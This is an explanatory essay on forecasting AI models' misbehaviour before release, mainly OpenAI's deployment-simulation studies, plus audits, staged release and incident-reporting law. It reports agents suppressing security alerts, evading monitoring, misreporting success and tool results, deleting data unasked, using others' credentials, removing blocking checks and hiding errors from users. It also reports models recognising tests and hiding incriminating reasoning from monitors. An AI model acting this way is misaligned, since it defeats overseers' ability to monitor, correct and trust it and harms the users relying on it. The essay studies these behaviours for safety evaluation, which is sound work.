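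Testers accept dangerous behaviour in such a test because they assume it can't hurt anyone. When that assumption failed, the test became a deployment that exposed real systems to a model without its normal safeguards. A model that correctly recognises a test may also wrongly assume that its actions have no consequences, and treat a real system as part of the exercise.

OpenAI says that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in cybersecurity tests fell more than 100-fold when it added the software and standing instructions used in ChatGPT. This is a much larger effect of set-up than any in Gringras's study, and it suggests that the original tests greatly overstated the risk from ordinary ChatGPT use. But the figure is the company's own, and it comes from tests rather than records of actual use. The reduction is also hard to interpret without the starting rate. A 100-fold drop would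 leave one incident in 1,000 attempts if the original rate was one in ten, and one in a million if it was one in 10,000.

Real use can also reveal behaviour that tests missed. In November 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a coding agent, told in October not to send Slack messages, had later applied the instruction to automated security alerts and directed another agent to suppress them. Testers could easily recreate this situation now, but to catch the behaviour beforehand they would have had to think of it themselves. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe cases of agents misrepresenting their success in about 2% of them, and severe cases of agents evading monitoring about as often. The sessions came from a public collection and from the traffic of Zhang's own organisation, so the rates may differ for other users.

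Developers can build tests from failures seen in use. OpenAI paused internal use of one model because of its behaviour there under monitoring, then built new tests from the failures it had observed. The company reports that improving the model's results on these tests also led to safer behaviour in production. This is better evidence than a higher test score alone, because the company also checked the model's behaviour in production, but it applies only to kinds of failure that had already occurred.

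## Can harm from an AI system be forecast before release?

*Deployment simulation* is meant to warn a developer of a model's failures before release. The developer has the unreleased model reply to real conversations that people had with an older model, and uses the share of bad replies to forecast how often the new model will misbehave. OpenAI devised this version of the method for ChatGPT and has also compared its forecasts with what happened after release. Both the forecasts and the comparisons cover only how often a model misbehaves, because OpenAI did not record what happened to the people who read the replies.

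### How the forecast is made

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. The researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. They keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. Software searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
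4. Another model grades each reply for known kinds of misbehaviour. The share it flags is the forecast, which the researchers freeze along with the grading instructions.
5. After release, they grade a sample of the new model's real replies in the same way and compare the rates.

A random sample of real messages doesn't need reweighting. If 2% of real messages are about medicines, about 2% of the test messages will be too, so no one has to define that subgroup or measure its size.

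Williams and colleagues tracked 20 behaviours using about 1.3 million conversations with four models in the GPT-5 series, from August 2025 to March 2026. Eleven of the behaviours were kinds of disallowed content, such as replies that reinforce a user's delusions, and most of the others were kinds of dishonesty, such as inventing the result of a web search.

The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, the day before they first looked at the results. The main results use this second set. Nobody could have adjusted those forecasts to fit the outcome, but they came too late to inform the decision to release GPT-5.4.

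### How accurate were the forecasts?

OpenAI already used *challenging prompts*, real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, when deciding whether to launch a model. Simulation and challenging prompts both cover nine kinds of disallowed content. Across three releases, there were 13 cases in which the rate of one of these kinds rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of them (92%), and challenging prompts did so in 7 (54%). Across all 20 behaviours, simulation correctly predicted the direction of changes that large 84% of the time.

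The difference between 92% and 54% slightly overstates simulation's advantage. Three of the challenging prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where no model had failed on any prompt, so the test showed no change, which the researchers counted as wrong. Of the other ten changes, challenging prompts predicted seven correctly and simulation predicted nine. Only four of the 13 changes involved GPT-5.4, the one model whose forecasts were frozen before anyone saw the results. Simulation predicted all four correctly, and challenging prompts predicted two.

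The assumption that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2 was harder to beat. The researchers had chosen a score in advance that penalises a forecast for making the observed counts improbable. Simulation scored better on 11 of the 20 behaviours but slightly worse on average, so the results don't support the claim that it beats assuming no change. Without one behaviour, fabricated facts, simulation would have scored better on average. The researchers had originally entered GPT-5.2's rate for that behaviour as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, an error that favoured simulation, and they corrected it after seeing the results.

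On average, simulation gave more accurate forecasts than the rates estimated from challenging prompts (p = 0.047), but this result includes a correction the researchers made after seeing the outcome. The forecasts registered before release had no statistically significant advantage over either alternative.

These are some of the individual forecasts, in cases per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
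|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first row shows that the method can be useful. GPT-5.4 misreported its tools about three times as often as GPT-5.2, and the forecast was almost exactly right. The worst error was for *calculator hacking*, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as though it had searched for something. This behavior was about 21 times as common as forecast. The error for emotional dependence was smaller but may matter more, since isolated heavy users could be especially vulnerable to such dependence. The forecast was too low for eight of the 11 kinds of disallowed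 content.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that the typical (median) forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, and that forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Even a crude forecast will correlate with the outcome, because some behaviours are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for simulation and 0.87 for simply repeating GPT-5.2's rates. Both methods were typically off by a factor of about 1.5.

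Simulation is mainly useful when a model's behaviour changes. It predicted the rate of a behaviour more accurately than assuming no change in 8 of the 11 cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 where it changed less. A developer doesn't know in advance which behaviours will change, but it most needs to know about the large changes.

### Where the errors came from

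A forecast can be wrong because people say different things to the new model, or because the simulated ChatGPT differs from the real one. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on its own real conversations as well as on GPT-5.2's.

A fairly good forecast can result from two errors that partly cancel out. Suppose a behaviour occurs 40 times per 100,000 replies in real use, but 20 times in a simulation based on GPT-5.4's own conversations. Those conversations are the right ones, so the software must be causing the twofold error. In a simulation based on GPT-5.2's conversations, the behaviour occurs 25 times. The change in conversations adds an error of a factor of 1.25 in the opposite direction, so the final forecast is too low by a factor of only 1.6.

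Most of the largest errors came from the software. With a perfect copy of ChatGPT, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was generating replies through a different system from the one that serves users. They say they have since fixed this. This is encouraging because a developer can fix its own software more easily than it can predict what people will type.

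Comparing one simulation with another can also remove some of the error. Simulated harassment rates were 37.6 for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4, far below the real rates of 56.0 and 63.4. Applying the same proportional fall to GPT-5.2's real rate gives a forecast of 54.4 for GPT-5.4, much closer to its real rate than the simulated 36.5. As with medical treatments, the relative effect carried over better than the absolute rate. For non-violent wrongdoing, though, the same adjustment made the forecast worse, lowering it from 12.0 to 8.0 when the real rate was 11.4.

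Rates also changed while the same model was in use, and for the typical behaviour they varied more during that time than between one model and the next. OpenAI was also changing the models' standing instructions, which may explain part of the variation. Forecasting from only the most recent conversations might help, but a forecast made in March could be wrong by May even if the model stayed the same.

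### Does the model notice the simulation?

Real conversations should give a model fewer signs that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own work as tests or real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of records from standard tests as tests, but 5.38% of real conversations. OpenAI reports 5.1% for simulated conversations. The model reasoned about how it was being graded or supervised in 0.12% of real conversations, compared with 0.84% to 76% of records from standard tests.

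This is strong evidence for ordinary chats, although the standard tests were easy to recognise as tests. Many used exam-style questions or asked for a file called "solution". The few real conversations that the model mistook for tests mostly came from people trying out its abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

### Whose conversations, and which failures?

The forecasts describe only part of ChatGPT's use. The researchers used conversations only from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded Temporary Chats (which don't appear in a user's history), business accounts, OpenAI's employees, conversations with attached files, and outside software that connects directly to the models. People may well choose a Temporary Chat for the subjects they find most sensitive, such as suicide or abuse. Both the forecasts and the outcomes leave these conversations out,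 so a forecast could match the outcome perfectly even if the rate in the excluded conversations was quite different.

Grading errors can make a forecast look more accurate than it is. If the grader misses half of all harmful replies in both the simulation and real use, a true rate of 20 per 100,000 will be measured as 10 in both, and the forecast will look perfect even though it is half the true rate. The grader also relies on the model's written reasoning to detect some kinds of deception, so it may miss them if future models' written reasoning reveals less.

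The simulation covers only one reply. If a new model is slightly warmer, users may confide in it more, and after a month their conversations may be very different from those they had with the old model. In early experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates. But those experiments estimated the rate of bad replies, not the effects of a long relationship with a chatbot.

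OpenAI says it doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest over-sampling risky conversations and correcting for it afterwards. This still wouldn't reveal a failure that depends on a feature the old model didn't have.

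The search for new misbehaviour can also miss behaviours that are too rare. The researchers assumed they would notice anything that appeared at least ten times in roughly 700,000 conversations with GPT-5.4. A behaviour that occurs once in 35,000 conversations would appear about 20 times on average, so it would very probably pass that threshold. The researchers found nothing new. The only evidence that the search works is that it would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release, but calculator hacking was fairly common.

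### Simulating an agent's tools

Simulation is harder for agents, which edit files, run programs and send requests over a network. Letting an unreleased model do this on live systems could cause the damage the developer wants to forecast. OpenAI therefore uses a second language model to simulate the tools. When the agent tries to read a file, the second model generates the response the real system would probably have given.

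Williams and colleagues used a model to simulate continuations of roughly 120,000 coding tasks done inside OpenAI. They gave it a copy of the code as it stood at the time, the record of the original session, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to some network services. Another model then compared the real and simulated continuations and tried to pick the real one. It mistook the simulation for the real one only 11.6% of the time when the simulating model had none of these resources, and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, almost the 50% expected from guessing.

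Newer models may be better at recognizing simulations. OpenAI repeated the exercise for GPT-5.6 Sol, with that model as judge. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the judge chose the simulated version over the real one 42% of the time. The tasks differed, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. OpenAI warns in its December 2026 account of how it measures alignment that inconsistent tool responses can still reveal a simulation, even when the task is real.

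### Forecasts for later models

OpenAI now publishes forecasts when it releases some models. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it predicted about as much disallowed content as for GPT-5.5. It expected disallowed sexual content to rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and disallowed replies on mental health to fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI tested each behaviour at the 10% significance level without correcting for the number of tests, so about one in ten unchanged behaviours would appear to change by chance.

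By then, OpenAI should have been able to check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5. But it had changed the simulation so much that it considered a fair comparison infeasible, and it said it would prioritize making one possible in future. Improving the method made sense, but GPT-5.4 was still the only model for which researchers had frozen forecasts before seeing the results and the forecasts had been publicly checked.

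The GPT-5.5 forecasts also show how hard it is to act on a warning. *GPT 5.5*, by thezvi, reports that they pointed to more overconfident answers and more cases of the model pretending to be human. OpenAI thought the grader might be wrongly flagging the new model more often. Thezvi replies that a developer without time to investigate must assume the worst. That rule is sensible for serious harms, but for mild ones it could delay a release over a grading error.

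OpenAI simulated its own coding work to forecast how GPT-5.6 Sol would behave as an agent. The simulation predicted that Sol would more often do things a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. When OpenAI monitored its staff's actual use of the model, it found increases of similar size. However, some of the simulated tasks came from staff using a nearly finished version of Sol, so the forecast did not rely only on data from an older model.

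For the next major model, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. It also reports that Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its written reasoning. If the monitor relied on that reasoning, as it did for Sol, it could have missed some of Astra's misbehaviour, which would explain part of the fall. This probably doesn't explain the whole fall, because OpenAI's other tests also found Astra better behaved, but the flags alone can't show how much of the fall reflects better behaviour.

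### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers can't use ChatGPT's private conversations, but they can run the same procedure on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Williams and colleagues had three models answer 100,000 of these conversations. The resulting forecasts were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private conversations. In 63.9% of comparisons between two models, the WildChat forecasts correctly identified which would misbehave more often, when guessing would be right 50% of the time.

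Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found that 95% of WildChat forecasts came within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. This accuracy is enough to distinguish a behaviour that occurs once in 100 replies from one that occurs once in 100,000, but not to detect a doubling. For six behaviours linked to agents, such as claiming to have finished a task, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest. This is unsurprising, because about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were just a single greeting.

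Outsiders also usually can't read a model's full reasoning. In Williams and colleagues' data, hiding this reasoning from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviour from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though the difference could be due to chance. Sheahan and Carroll found that forecasts of concealed uncertainty worsened most, with errors about three times as large.

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four developers. A separate automated audit by Anthropic had covered 11 of them, and the two methods ranked those 11 almost identically. This may be because ordinary conversations provide some evidence about more dangerous behaviour, or because both methods mostly detect common faults such as overconfidence. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which. The grader was an OpenAI model and may have favoured OpenAI's models. WildChat consists of conversations with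 older OpenAI models, and nobody appears to have compared WildChat forecasts with another company's private records.

### Other ways to learn what a model will do

Several other methods address questions that deployment simulation leaves open:

| Method | Question it answers | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment simulation | How often will the new model misbehave in the conversations people have now? | Misses rare failures and new kinds of use |
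| Fixed tests | Has a known fault become better or worse? | Doesn't give the rate in real use |
| Adversarial auditing | Can a determined search make the model do serious harm? | Doesn't show how likely that is in real use |
| Field test | What happens when people use the system for a particular task? | Usually too small to measure rare harm |
| Staged release | What happens when real users adapt to the model? | Exposes people before anyone knows the answer |

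In *adversarial auditing*, OpenAI gives other AI agents a large amount of computing power to look for ways to make a model misbehave. The agents change the task or its surroundings, watch what the model does and try again. According to the December account, models in these audits used other people's credentials, removed checks that blocked their progress, and invented records to replace lost data without telling the user. Such failures may be too rare for a simulation to include, or too dangerous to wait for in real use. When an audit reveals a gap in the fixed tests, OpenAI builds a new test to compare later models.

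Field tests also measure what people do with an AI system's replies. In 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), a programme that examines an application at three levels: testers check what it can do, red-teamers try to make it break its rules, and ordinary people use it under normal conditions. In one pilot task, the application had to discuss a television series without giving away the plot, a harmless stand-in for protecting sensitive information.

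A field test could show whether people believe a false answer or overlook a warning, which a grader can't tell from reading the text. But one task in NIST's ARIA program tests whether a chatbot reveals the end of a television series. Spoilers don't injure anyone, so a low failure rate on that task is weak evidence of how often a chatbot will injure someone. NIST does not appear to have compared ARIA results with harm after an application's release.

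A *staged release* gives a model to a limited group first. In 2019 OpenAI released GPT-2, an early language model, in four steps from the smallest version to the largest, partly to watch for misuse. The GPT-5.6 models also began with a limited preview. According to thezvi's *GPT-5.6*, only users approved by the White House had access to it, and OpenAI wanted to learn whether its safeguards limited misuse while still letting legitimate users work normally.

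Approved users can answer the second question much better than the first, because an approval process is meant to keep out people who want to do harm and probably also keeps out most teenagers and people in crisis. A developer could better estimate harm among the public by giving the new model to a random 1% of users and comparing them with the rest. With 800 million weekly users, that is eight million people. If 0.15% of them show signs of suicidal planning, as OpenAI once estimated for ChatGPT, the group would include about 12,000 people at risk. That might be enough to detect a change in how the model replies to them, but if the new model is worse, it would hurt those same people. A sensible order is to simulate, audit and fix the faults first, then release the model in stages with a rule for when to stop.

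### What must developers monitor and report?

The EU's AI Act sets the broadest duties. Providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used to select job applicants, must collect data on how the systems perform for as long as they are in use. They must report a serious incident within 15 days, or within ten days if someone has died. In 2026 the EU postponed these rules to December 2027 for some high-risk systems and August 2028 for others. Since August 2025, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had to track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office without undue delay.

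The Act also sets requirements for high-risk systems before they go on sale, covering risk management, testing, data quality and accuracy (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026, *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*). NIST's voluntary guidance tells developers to consider whether evidence from a test applies to the intended setting. Mukundan and colleagues would go further and require an organisation to state the exact claim behind each important use of AI. If the evidence did not support the claim, the organisation would have to narrow the use, find more evidence or withdraw the claim.

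American law is narrower. Since January 2026, California has required developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law is aimed at catastrophes, which it defines as single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. It also covers some smaller events, such as an injury caused by losing control of a model. A chatbot's part in one person's suicide would probably not count. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident.

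A separate California law requires operators of companion chatbots to report each year, from July 2027, how many times they referred users to crisis services. That number can rise because more users are in distress, because the chatbot has become better at detecting distress, or because the service has grown, so it can't show whether a chatbot has become safer.

None of these laws appears to require a developer to forecast how often a model will misbehave, or to publish the actual rate after release. Incident reports can't show that rate, just as doctors' reports of side effects can't show how common the effects are.

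Some developers disclose more than the law requires. In September 2026, OpenAI described six cases of misaligned behaviour from about the previous six months of training and testing. According to Business Today's *From rogue uploads to hallucinated data*, one model wrote notes telling itself to hide errors from users, and another used a leaked access key without permission. Other developers can check their own models for the same faults, but six cases that a company chose to publish can't show how common such behaviour is.

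### Can outsiders check a forecast?

Williams and colleagues registered their forecasts on a public website, so anyone can confirm what they predicted and when. But outsiders currently have to rely on OpenAI for the actual rates, which come from private conversations. No independent team appears to have repeated the comparison. OpenAI published several results that count against its own method, including the finding that it was no more accurate than assuming no change, which makes selective reporting less likely. But OpenAI also chose the behaviours, wrote the grading instructions and decided which conversations to exclude.

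*Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour* (Chan, 2024) proposes that a regulator could test a developer's predictions about its model. The regulator would write new tests, describe them to the developer and ask how the model would do, without letting the developer run them first. A developer whose predictions were little better than chance would clearly not understand how its own results generalise, and the regulator could ask for more testing or block the release. However, heavier penalties for underestimating danger would encourage developers to exaggerate it. Chan suggests also judging the reasoning behind each prediction.

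Real use would test a developer's forecasts better than a new set of questions, since nobody can run next month's conversations in advance. Before release, the developer could give an auditor its forecasts, its grading instructions and a working copy of the grader. The auditor would later run the grader on a random sample of real conversations, inside the company's own systems, and publish the counts. Subject experts should also read some of the replies that the grader passed, because otherwise the audit would repeat the grader's mistakes. The company would not have to release any conversations, although users might reasonably object to an outsider reading them.

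An audit of a chatbot's replies would check the rate of bad replies but not the number of people harmed. There is a census of fatal car crashes, but no comparable record links deaths or injuries to chatbot use. Building one would require coroners and hospitals to record what people had discussed with an AI system, which families may not know or may not want to say.
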